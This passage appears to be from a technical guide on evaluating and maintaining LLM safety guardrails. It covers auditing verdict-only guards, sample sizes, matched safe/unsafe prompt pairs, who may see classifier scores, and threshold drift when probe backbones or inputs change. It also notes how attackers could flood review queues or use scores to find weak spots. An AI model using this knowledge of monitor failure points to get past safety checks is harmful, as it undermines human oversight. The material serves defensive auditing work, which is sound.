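Reviewers are scarce and get tired. If 2% of 100,000 daily prompts fall into the band and each takes a minute, review takes 33 hours a day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) notes that most research on deferral assumes an expert whose performance never changes, and treats reviewers' fatigue as something attackers can exploit. Someone who knows roughly where the band lies could fill the queue with borderline prompts. An operator with a fixed number of reviewers should therefore rank doubtful items by how much a review would help, and work down the list until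 capacity runs out. Severity scores help with this ranking, since they would put an ambiguous question about a pathogen ahead of any number of ambiguous insults.

It is less clear how reliable severity labels are. The 63% to 70% agreement on FlexBench is between an LLM and people, so it doesn't measure how well people agree with each other. When Yin and colleagues had at least three people label each of 200 responses, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.53. They describe this as comparable to earlier results for safe/unsafe labels. Disagreement between neighbouring tiers also matters only if the operator's threshold lies between them. If the threshold is between "low" and "moderate", for example, "high" and "extreme" become the same label.

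### Where two answers are enough

A service with one policy, two possible actions and no reviewers gains little from a third answer, because it would still have to assign the middle label to one of the two actions. It can instead set its threshold based on the harm from each type of error or on a maximum error rate. A third answer also adds little for categories in which every violation gets the same treatment, such as sexual content involving minors.

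Severity training doesn't clearly improve safe/unsafe verdicts either. On public benchmarks with binary labels, FlexGuard's average F1 for prompts was 84.0%, the same as Qwen3Guard's in loose mode and slightly below BingoGuard's 84.4%. For responses, FlexGuard scored less than a point higher than Qwen3Guard. When Yin and colleagues trained BingoGuard without the severity task, its average F1 on three public response benchmarks was 84.5%, compared with 84.1% with the task.

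A severity scale is worth the extra labelling for a vendor whose customers enforce different rules, or for a team that must decide which of a thousand flags to read first. Deferring a decision to review is worthwhile when mistakes are serious enough to justify the reviewer's time and the answer can wait. Other operators will usually gain more from a few hundred labelled prompts and a better threshold.

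## Testing a guardrail that reveals only its verdict

An outside auditor often gets a single word back for each prompt. Information theory measures how much such an answer is worth. If a guard flags a share p of the prompts it receives, one verdict carries on average

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

A verdict carries at most one bit of information, which happens when the guard flags half of its prompts. If the guard flags only 1%, a verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average, because an auditor who always guessed "safe" would predict 99% of the verdicts correctly. A score with 1,000 equally common values would carry about 10 bits. Real scores bunch together and carry less, but still far more than a verdict.

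Suppose the threshold is 0.5. The question about the locked door scores 0.38 and passes. If an update raises its score to 0.49, the question still passes, so the auditor can't see that the score has risen or that it is now just below the threshold.

If the verdict changes to "unsafe", the new model may score the question higher, or the company may have lowered the threshold below 0.38. Testing more prompts can sometimes show that a lower threshold isn't the only change. Lowering a single threshold can only add flags, so if some prompts gain a flag while others lose theirs, and the verdicts are otherwise stable, something else has changed. If prompts only gain flags, either explanation is still possible.

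An auditor who tests a whole chatbot may not know which component refused a request. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, ran their own pipelines and knew the fixed text that replaced each blocked answer, so they could count the guard's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. The same guard, WildGuard, produced 0%, 41–45% or 99% of the refusals, depending on the input the evaluation gave it. In another comparison, two guarded systems refused similar numbers of harmful requests, 100 and 91 out of 100, but the first system's guard produced 99 of its refusals and the second's produced none. An outsider who can query the guard directly avoids this problem.

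### How many prompts a test needs

If a guard flags none of 300 prompts labelled safe, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below about 1%. The same calculation gives the 299 safe examples needed to set a threshold. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n prompts with no false flags is 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires 3,000 prompts with no false flags.

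A few false flags don't ruin the test, but they make it longer:

| False flags | Safe prompts needed for a 1% limit | For a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | 773 | about 7,750 |

The auditor has to choose a row before starting, because adding prompts after every failure until the guard passes gives it several chances to pass by luck.

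The shortest test also tends to fail good guards. A guard with a true flag rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of flagging none of 300 prompts. For such a guard to pass reliably, the test needs several times as many prompts and must allow some flags.

Comparing two guards takes more prompts than checking one against a limit. To detect a difference between false-positive rates p₁ and p₂, each guard needs about

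n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

safe prompts. The factor 7.85 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 1% and 2%, n is 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 per guard.

The formula assumes a separate random sample for each guard. Giving both guards the same prompts can reduce the number needed, because only the prompts on which they disagree matter. If the guard with the 2% rate flags everything the other guard flags plus another 1% of the prompts, about 800 shared prompts are enough. If their false flags are unrelated, sharing prompts hardly reduces the number needed.

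A sample of similar prompts can give much less information than its size suggests. A set of 3,000 prompts made by filling 30 templates with different names may give little more information than 30 separate prompts, because a guard that passes one version of a template will probably pass the others.

Unsafe prompts are scarcer, so estimates of recall are usually less precise. A guard that catches 80 of 100 unsafe prompts has a recall between about 71% and 87%. If an auditor reports only "80%", readers may rank guards by differences too small for the test to detect.

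### Locating the boundary

A verdict is most informative when the auditor can't predict it, so the most useful prompts are close to the guard's boundary. One way to find that boundary is to write matched pairs of prompts, one safe and one unsafe, that are otherwise as similar as possible. For example, one prompt could ask how to open one's own front door and the other how to open the front door of a neighbour who is on holiday. If the guard flags only the second, the boundary lies between them. If it flags both, it is probably reacting to something they share, such as the subject or a single word. If it passes both, the guard permits even the clearly unsafe prompt.

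*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard for prompts, builds such pairs for every harmful subcategory in its policy. The safe versions use real users' framings, such as journalism, teaching or medical care, because a minimally edited sentence may be one that nobody would type. Natural prompts show an auditor better how the guard treats users, while minimal edits show more precisely which words matter.

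Items graded by severity show where the boundary lies on a longer scale. Suppose an auditor sends 100 prompts from each of five tiers and gets these (invented) results:

| Severity | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| benign | 2% |
| low | 12% |
| moderate | 55% |
| high | 90% |
| extreme | 96% |

The boundary runs through the moderate tier, so the guard is too lenient if the operator's policy forbids everything from "low" upwards. The 55% could mean that the guard ranks moderate prompts well but has its threshold in the middle of them, or that it ranks them almost at random. A new threshold would help only in the first case, and the verdicts don't show which case applies.

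An auditor also has to separate severity from how obvious the harm is. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) rates prompts for obviousness from 1 (unmistakably harmful) to 5 (apparently benign), with 3 for prompts that classifiers are expected to label either safe or unsafe. If the severe prompts in an auditor's set are also the most bluntly worded, the wording alone could explain a rise in flags from tier to tier. Including both plainly worded and ambiguous prompts in every tier separates the two effects.

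If the operator can write the policy, an auditor can hold the item constant and change the policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the terms of service. Claude Haiku judged this unsafe when the policy used "must not" and safe when it used "is prohibited from", although the two phrases mean the same thing. In another case, GPT-5.4-mini judged a borderline marketing email unsafe under a strict policy and safe under a lenient one, as it should have. The study separates changes that the policy explains from those it doesn't, because an auditor who only counted changed verdicts would treat both cases as instability.

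### Repeating the same prompts

A single changed verdict may also be due to chance, since some guards can give different verdicts on the same prompt. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* found that two independent runs of a reasoning guard disagreed on 2.5% of texts. If an auditor runs 1,000 such texts through this guard in March and again in April, about 25 verdicts will differ even if the company has changed nothing. Running the test twice on the first day gives a baseline rate of disagreement for later comparisons.

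Repeats are most useful on borderline prompts, where ten repeats of the same prompt will almost certainly produce both verdicts if the guard's verdicts vary. Ten identical verdicts don't prove that a guard is deterministic, because a prompt that it nearly always passes can produce them too.

Repeated tests can reveal changes that a company hasn't announced. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe AI Watchman, a system they built to run such tests. Every two weeks, it sends texts from Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues to OpenAI's moderation interface and asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat them. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion. Dai and colleagues mention political events that coincided with these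 changes, but they can't establish the cause from outside. The chat models' refusals may come from the models themselves rather than from a separate guardrail, so only the results for the moderation interface describe a guardrail alone.

Large audits can uncover systematic faults without access to a system's internals. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. They found that the services often relied on words for social groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. All five missed much of the hate speech that avoided slurs and wrongly flagged replies that argued against hate. Most providers did not disclose which model version they were running, so the audit is hard to repeat on the same system.

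### What no number of verdicts can show

Verdicts give the auditor only one operating point. With more prompts, the auditor can locate this point more precisely but can't recover the rest of the guard's trade-off curve, which shows recall and the false-positive rate at every threshold. If only this point is known, a guard with recall r and false-positive rate f can have an AUROC anywhere from r × (1 − f) to 1 − f × (1 − r). The guard in the first example, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, could have an AUROC from 0.76 to 0.99, so its ranking could be anything from mediocre to nearly perfect.

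*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, June 2025) compared 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 examples. It drew on over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight areas, including finance, law and education. LLMs with weak safety training wrote examples that broke each rule, then were told to make each example safe with minimal edits. The labels come from how the examples were made, so if an edit left an example harmful, the benchmark would count a guard's correct flag as a false positive.

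The researchers reported F1, recall and the false-positive rate but not AUPRC. They said that several commercial services, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, did not expose a score (Amazon has since added one), and that there was no clear evidence that the token probabilities of open guards are calibrated. The missing scores are a real obstacle to comparing all 19 systems. The calibration concern is a weaker reason, because AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their calibration. The researchers could have reported AUPRC for the open guards and left the other cells empty.

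Without it, some of the comparisons have no winner. These results are for social media messages. The false-positive rates are approximate because calculating them from F1 and recall required assuming that half the examples are safe.

| Guard | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge 2 | 73.7% | 72.4% | 24% |
| WildGuard | 76.0% | 85.1% | 39% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1% | 81.6% | 48% |

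WildGuard beats Granite Guardian on both rates, so an operator who can't adjust either guard should prefer WildGuard on this data. MD-Judge 2 catches fewer unsafe messages than WildGuard but also flags fewer safe ones. At a lower threshold, it might reach 85% recall with either fewer or more false positives than WildGuard. If both guards returned scores, the tester could find out in minutes by setting them to the same false-positive rate and comparing their recall. Without scores, the tester can do this only if the vendor lets customers change the threshold.

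The same gap affects one of the benchmark's main conclusions. Average precision on social media was 70.1% and average recall was 47.9%. Kang and colleagues infer a "conservative bias" that trades more misses for fewer false alarms. But precision exceeds recall whenever a guard flags fewer items than are unsafe, which can happen because the threshold is too high or because the guard doesn't recognise the violation. On a balanced test set, those averages would also correspond to a false-positive rate of about 20%, and few operators would consider that rate conservative.

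Calibration is out of reach as well. The auditor can measure precision, but not how confident the guard was in each flag.

### Predicting whether a verdict is right

An operator may be unable to label live traffic because contracts or privacy rules forbid anyone from reading it. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, Microsoft, October 2026) proposes a way to look for errors under this restriction. It trains a separate model to take a prompt and the guard's verdict and estimate the probability that the verdict is correct. This model needs no access to the guard's score or weights, and no person sees the prompt.

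The test used 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract information and ordinary instructions. Each dataset served in turn as the unseen traffic. The evaluator was trained on the other twelve, which were labeled, and then judged the guard's verdicts on the thirteenth. The test used three open guards in place of closed ones.

The strongest evaluator was GPT-5.4, which received instructions and ten labelled examples. The researchers also tested fine-tuned smaller LLMs, including the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, and small neural networks that took numerical representations of the text as input. One version of these networks received only a noisy binary fingerprint, for services where not even a machine may read the original prompt. The table gives the share of verdicts that each evaluator judged correctly, averaged over the 13 datasets. An evaluator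 that marked every verdict as correct would score the guard's own accuracy.

| Guard | Guard's accuracy | GPT-5.4, best version | Phi-4 | Fingerprint only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 58% | 84.0% | 73.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 68% | 78.9% | 76.1% | 67.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B) | 69% | 82.7% | 76.2% | 72.1% |

GPT-5.4 gained up to 26 points over trusting the guard, but the gains were uneven. For Qwen3Guard, the best version improved on only 6 of the 13 datasets. For GPT-OSS-Safeguard, it found 62% of the wrong verdicts, and 74% of the verdicts it flagged as wrong were wrong.

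Much of the gain may simply come from asking a more capable model. With only two labels, judging whether a verdict is correct amounts to labelling the prompt, since an evaluator that rejects a "safe" verdict is calling the prompt unsafe. Reversing every verdict that GPT-5.4 rejects would therefore produce a guard with the accuracy in the table. Faulkner and colleagues don't report how well GPT-5.4 labels the same prompts without seeing the verdict. Nine of the 13 datasets also deal largely with prompt injection or extraction. Guards built for harmful content may not cover these attacks, and an evaluator can learn that such a guard misses them.

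The method can't yet replace measuring a guard's error rate. The evaluators that gave probabilities were poorly calibrated on unseen datasets (the lowest ECE was 20.6%), so averaging their probabilities could produce an estimate far from the guard's true accuracy. GPT-5.4, the best evaluator, gave no usable probabilities because its interface returned only its answer.

Ranking the verdicts by how likely an evaluator thought they were to be correct worked better. With the best evaluator for each guard, the researchers could keep the top 24% to 36% of verdicts with an error rate of at most 10%. But they used the test labels to find that cutoff, and an operator who can't read the traffic doesn't have those labels. *CorrectGuard* is therefore most useful for choosing which verdicts to send to a stronger model. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a closed commercial guard, since the study didn't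 test any.

*Proxy Confidence* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that don't expose probabilities. A moderately sized open model reads the same context and the agent's action, and the open model's token probabilities serve as a substitute confidence score. Such a score can also help find mistakes in a guard's verdicts, but because it comes from an outside model, it doesn't show how close a prompt came to the guard's own threshold.

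### Who should see the scores

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least query access to the system. Queries show how the actual product behaves and carry fewer risks than deeper access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. For guardrails, the two views are compatible, because queries can reveal that a service flags too many harmless prompts, but not whether a different threshold would fix it.

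The best argument for hiding a guardrail's score is that the score shows attackers how close each attempt came. An attacker who sees only "unsafe" needs more attempts, and the company may notice each one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that access to classifier scores helped government testers find weaknesses faster. Ordinary users lose little, because few of them would do anything with a score. But a guardrail that is hard to attack only because its score is hidden hasn't been shown to be robust, since it may have the same weaknesses and they will just take longer to find.

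The best argument for accountability is that the guard's mistakes harm people other than its vendor. A user whose harmless question keeps getting blocked can't tell whether the model is bad or the threshold is badly chosen, and a customer who has only the vendor's figures can't check them. Secrecy also lets a vendor hide that it never measured its error rates. Hartmann and colleagues ask providers to give more guidance on setting thresholds and to be more open about limitations, because customers otherwise have to work out both for themselves.

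A company can largely support outside testing while keeping scores from attackers by giving different people different access. Anyone may query the guard and see its verdict. Vetted auditors also get scores and logs that record the threshold, model version and policy version behind each verdict. They can then determine whether a changed verdict came from the model or the threshold, and publish a trade-off curve for a test set. The curve shows customers how good the guard is without revealing any particular prompt's score to an attacker.

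This arrangement already exists in part. Anthropic gave scores, documentation and early versions of its classifiers to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. It also runs public programmes that pay people who report weaknesses. The UK institute says that non-public tools and details of the safeguards helped its evaluations. Both accounts come from participants, and neither compares the results with those of a team that saw only verdicts.

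Query limits and monitoring for repeated queries protect the public tier, but they can also stop honest audits. An auditor who sends matched pairs and repeats borderline prompts looks much like someone searching for a way past the guardrail. A test with 3,000 safe prompts takes 50 minutes at one query per second but a month at 100 queries a day, and the company may replace the model in that time. Registered auditors therefore need higher limits and an assurance that the company won't close their accounts for running a test.

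If a company vets its own auditors, it can favour those who are unlikely to embarrass it. Hartmann and colleagues found systematic faults, and AI Watchman found unannounced changes, both without access to the systems' internals. Privileged access for a few auditors should therefore supplement public querying, not replace it. For most guards, there is a good case for hiding individual scores from the public. The case for hiding error rates and trade-off curves is much weaker, because they describe the guard's average performance and give an attacker no feedback on a particular attempt.

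## Keeping the threshold valid after an update

An operator picks a threshold that few safe items score above at the time. If safe items later score differently, the same threshold produces a different false-positive rate. This can happen when a developer retrains the classifier or updates another model whose internal states the classifier takes as input. It can also happen when the traffic changes, for instance when a service that used to receive only chat messages starts to process emails. A change in policy can also affect the rate, because it can alter the scores, the correct labels or both.

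### Same ranking, different error rate

Suppose the raw scores of safe items follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Raw scores, such as the difference between two logits, can lie outside the range from 0 to 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of safe items. If an update adds 0.5 to every score, the same threshold flags every item that used to score at least 1.83, which is 3.4% of safe items. On a day with 99,000 safe prompts, false alarms rise from about 990 to about 3,300.

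AUROC stays the same, because the order of the items doesn't change. If the unsafe items start with a mean of 3 and the same spread, the figures are:

| Update | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| every score rises by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| every score falls by 0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.983 |

The fall is harder to notice than the rise. Users complain about blocked questions, but nobody complains when a guard passes more harmful ones.

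Multiplying every score by 1.2 would also leave AUROC unchanged but raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 2.6%.

### Frozen probes on updated models

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured such shifts across 16 public model updates. Their classifiers were probes, which are linear classifiers on a language model's hidden states. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that represents a token at one of the model's layers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes its hidden states anyway. But each probe depends on one particular model's hidden states, and an update to that model changes them.

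The researchers trained each probe on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 safe prompts from Aegis 2.0 or WildGuardMix, and set its threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of safe prompts. They then replaced the model with its successor, kept the probe and threshold unchanged, and rescored the same test prompts. They repeated the split between threshold-setting and test prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results to reduce the influence of chance.

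The first phase covered seven updates, two of which were also tested on a second dataset, making nine cases. Six of the updates replaced a base model, which only continues text, with the version trained to follow instructions, and one replaced a base model with a newer base model. The second phase also had nine cases, made up of new releases of instruction-following models and single steps in their training.

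At the 1% target, the false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 cases in the first phase and 2 of 9 in the second. In one second-phase case, it fell by more than half. Six of the 18 cases show the range:

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
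| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% | 68% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% | 57% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first instruction training | 5.9 | 71% | 90% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, next training step | 1.1 | 83% | 84% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

The largest rise in the false-alarm rate, in the first row, was from 1.01% to 15.12%. On a day with 99,000 safe prompts, that is about 15,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. The factor of 17.4 is higher than the ratio of these two rates because it is the average of the ratios from the individual splits. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 cases.

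In all ten cases where the false-positive rate doubled, recall rose too, so the harm was extra false alarms. In the last row of the table, the guard lost half its recall, and a team that monitored only false alarms would have mistaken that update for an improvement.

Two models can have very similar hidden states and still need different thresholds. Between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, a common measure of hidden-state similarity never fell below 0.993, where 1 is the maximum, yet the false-positive rate tripled. A small amount of fine-tuning can also make a new threshold necessary. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on safety data for only 25 steps and found a false-positive rate of 21 times the target at the worst-affected layer. The same number of steps on general instructions raised it to 1.6 times the target. Each figure comes from a single training run.

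With a target of 5% instead of 1%, the rate doubled in only 5 of the 18 cases. The bell curve predicts this pattern, since a shift of 0.5 multiplies a 1% rate by 3.4 but a 5% rate by 2.5. The same shift adds more percentage points to the 5% rate (7.6) than to the 1% rate (2.4), so a looser threshold isn't safer. The researchers also tested whether the error exceeded the ordinary variation between samples, and detected damage in two of seven updates at 1% and six of seven at 5%.

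### Judging a probe by its ranking

AUROC is still worth checking, because an update can also damage the ranking. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes on two models with 12 kinds of update. It counted a probe as stale if its AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3% of tests, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54%. Probes for personal information degraded most and probes for refusals least. A small fall in AUROC could also accompany a larger loss of recall at a strict threshold. For probes that detect harmful prompts, the median fall in AUROC was 0.024, while the median fall in recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 10 percentage points.

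Duan did not report the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold, which is the rate an operator sees after an update. By Duan's criteria, none of Shire and Kim's 18 cases is stale, although the false-positive rate at least doubled or halved in 11 of them. Fine-tuning also harmed the ranking more in Duan's main fine-tuning tests, where the median fall in AUROC was 0.037, than in Shire and Kim's, where it was about 0.009. The two studies used different models, data and tasks, and nobody has established which difference matters.

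### Checking with stored safe prompts

An operator can detect a shifted threshold without labelling anything new, by keeping the safe prompts that set the threshold and scoring them again with the updated model. Shire and Kim's check works as follows:

1. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores before and after the update.
2. Assume that both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and calculate the share of each curve that lies above the threshold.
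3. Divide the new share by the old one, and raise an alarm if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

If the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1, the threshold of 2.33 lies (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.1 = 1.66 standard deviations above the new mean. About 4.8% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, nearly five times the original 1%, so the check raises an alarm.

The researchers tested the check on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase, a larger set than the 18 main cases. They compared it with a rule based on Duan's two AUROC criteria and with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which detects any difference between two distributions.

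| Check | Damaged cases caught | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of flagged stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting the flagged prompts works about as well as the bell-curve estimate and is easier to explain. The estimate uses every score, while the count depends on the few prompts near the threshold, about ten out of 1,000 at a 1% target. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test catches the most damage but raises an alarm for nearly half of the harmless updates, because it also responds to the many score changes that don't affect the share above the threshold.

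The mean and the spread of the safe scores are both necessary. In the second phase, Shire and Kim looked at 22 combinations of update and layer in which the false-positive rate had clearly changed. The new mean and spread together reproduced the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 17 combinations, while the new mean alone did so in nine.

Testing only a sample of ordinary safe prompts can miss a rise in false positives on safe prompts that sound sensitive. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate rose by a factor of only 1.2 on WildGuardMix but more than doubled on the safe prompts in XSTest. Many users ask harmless questions about medicine or crime, which are closer to XSTest's prompts than to the average prompt.

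### Resetting the threshold

When the check raises an alarm, the operator can rescore the stored prompts with the updated model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. This takes one pass through the model and no new labels, but the operator must have stored the full text of the prompts, not just their old scores. In the nine first-phase cases, resetting the threshold this way brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. An operator who needs a guarantee, not just a rate close to the target on average, can apply the conformal rule to the new scores if the stored prompts still resemble the traffic.

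Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the old recall. In the Mistral case with the largest rise, recall was 40% before the update and 79% after it, but with 15% false positives. Resetting the threshold lowered recall to 35%. If that is too low, the operator has to retrain the probe.

The threshold can also be reset using live traffic instead of stored prompts, by moving it until the guard flags the same share of traffic as before. This works only while the share of harmful prompts stays constant. When that share rose from 1% to 5% in Shire and Kim's test, this method raised the threshold so far that the false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and recall fell to between 21% and 32%.

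Duan recommends realignment, a formula that translates the updated model's hidden states back into the old model's. Realignment repaired the ranking in all 111 stale cases that needed it, but the threshold can still be wrong after the ranking is repaired. In Shire and Kim's first phase, one version of realignment left the false-positive rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all nine cases, and another did so in six. An operator who realigns a probe should measure the false-positive rate afterwards and reset the threshold if necessary.

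### How far the probe results apply

The counts of 8 in 9 and 2 in 9 don't prove that turning a base model into an assistant does more damage than a later update, because the two phases were tested differently. The first used raw prompts, while the second used the chat format for instruction-following models, different data and a different way of averaging hidden states. Both second-phase cases where the rate doubled also involved a change in the format or the system text around the prompt. When Shire and Kim read only the last position of the input instead of averaging over the message, the rate didn't double in either case, and in one it fell by at least half.

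Shire and Kim also chose the first-phase updates without a fixed rule and defined the cutoffs after seeing some results. Their models had at most 9 billion parameters. An anonymous study they cite also found stable rankings and drifting thresholds at a 5% target, so the pattern is less likely to be an accident of their setup.

None of this measures how often guards such as Llama Guard need a new threshold. These guards take text as input, so updating the protected LLM doesn't change how they score a given prompt. But the update can change the responses they score, and Liu and colleagues found that a guard's calibration depends on which LLM generated the response. Retraining the guard can also shift its scores, as in the bell-curve example. Nobody has published a comparable count of how often this happens between versions of a text guard. One obstacle is that Llama Guard's harm categories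 also changed between versions, which is why Shire and Kim excluded those versions.

### When the inputs change

A threshold can fail even if nobody touches the classifier. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for four detectors of prompt injection so that each flagged 1% of 399 ordinary safe prompts, then applied them to other safe inputs. Three were small dedicated classifiers, and the fourth was a general LLM, Qwen2.5-7B, that answered yes or no. These are the shares of safe inputs flagged:

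| Detector | Original prompts | Emails and tables | Prompts with trigger words | Safe prompts from a jailbreak dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 1.0% | 39.7% | 46.0% | 1.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | 1.0% | 14.5% | 19.2% | 16.6% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | 1.0% | 2.7% | 13.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 8.8% |

A 1% limit on 399 prompts allows only about four flags, so chance could explain a rate of 2% or 3% on other data, but not 46%.

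The Qwen detector had the opposite problem on documents. It missed 80.5% of the hidden instructions meant to change the LLM's task, although its AUROC was 0.909. Since it flagged only 0.1% of the safe documents, a lower threshold for documents would have caught more attacks and stayed within the 1% limit. No threshold would have helped ProtectAI-v2 much, because its AUROC on the same detection task was 0.42, worse than random guessing.

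Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested a classifier that reads internal attention values from Llama-3.1-8B. On WildJailbreak, a dataset it had not trained on, its AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850 and its F1 at a fixed threshold fell from 92.5% to 55.9%. They conclude that thresholds stop working before rankings do, but this comparison overstates the threshold's failure because F1 also depends on the share of harmful prompts. When they weighted harmful and safe prompts equally in both datasets, the threshold chosen on the old data gave an F1 of 79.0% on WildJailbreak, compared with 79.6% for the best possible threshold.

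Their result for a threshold set only on safe prompts is more worrying for operators. On WildJailbreak, that threshold caught 3% of harmful prompts, while one chosen with knowledge of the new data caught 25%.

A threshold that raises no false alarms on the stored items can still raise them on new ones. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* reports thresholds that flagged none of 192 legitimate agent replies. With new task templates and document formats, the same thresholds flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its false-positive rate on different safe traffic.

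### Warnings from hosted services

A customer of a hosted service may not know when the classifier changes. In its moderation guide, OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so custom policies that rely on its scores may need recalibration. The guide doesn't estimate how much scores might change. Its examples request "omni-moderation-latest", a name that doesn't identify a fixed version. OpenAI's note for developers describes a version with 2024-09-26 in its name and cautions that the evaluations don't cover datasets newer than that date. A customer can record the version used in each test only if the service discloses it.

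AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* covers an update to Rekognition, its service for analysing images and video. The update replaced version 6.1 of the moderation model, adding some categories and modifying others. AWS advised existing video customers to review the new labels and confidence scores.

Providers that issue warnings like these leave the measurement to the customer. Someone who applies their own threshold to OpenAI's scores can send the same thousand safe texts every week and count how many score at or above the threshold.

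### A revalidation routine

An operator needs to store these things when setting a threshold:

- **Safe items.** A random sample from the service's own traffic, with full text and scores, that played no part in training. A thousand is a workable minimum for a 1% target, and 5,000 is better because about 50 items then lie above the threshold instead of ten. Chats, documents and major languages need separate samples.
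- **Difficult safe items.** A few hundred harmless questions that sound dangerous.
- **Unsafe items.** A few hundred, to measure recall and AUROC.
- **A record of the setup.** The threshold, its error rates, the policy text, the prompt format and the versions of the classifier and any model it reads.

Access to the stored items should be restricted and every change logged, because anyone who can alter them can also influence the threshold.

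The record has to cover the whole process that produces a score. A threshold can be kept only if that process stays fixed, according to *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026), a study of detectors for faulty products. Changing the system prompt, fine-tuning the model or quantizing it therefore calls for a new test. Duan's results on quantization are reassuring, but they concern only the ranking. Hardware matters less. When Shire and Kim moved one model to a different graphics processor, the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3%.

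The operator should run the stored items before a new version goes live, and on a regular schedule if a vendor can change the classifier without notice. Stored items can't reveal new traffic, so the operator also needs to label a fresh sample every month or so, and whenever the service adds a feature, language or group of users. The results determine what to do:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The false-positive rate on stored safe items doubles, halves or breaks the operator's own limit | Reset the threshold |
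| AUROC falls by 0.05 or more, or recall is too low after a reset | Retrain or replace the classifier |
| The rate is stable on stored items but not on fresh ones | Replace the stored items, then reset |
| The policy changes | Relabel the items, rescore them if the classifier reads the policy, then reset |

Relabelling matters even if no scores change. If a service decides to forbid all advice on opening locks, a classifier that doesn't take the policy as input still gives the question about the locked door a score of 0.38. But the question is now unsafe under the policy, and leaving it among the safe items would raise the threshold.

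In the bell-curve example, an operator with 5,000 stored safe items would see about 50 flags before the update and 170 after it. Moving the threshold from 2.33 to 2.83 brings the count back to 50 and recall back to 75%. The operator can make that change before releasing the new version to users.

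## Comparing guardrails and reporting their behaviour

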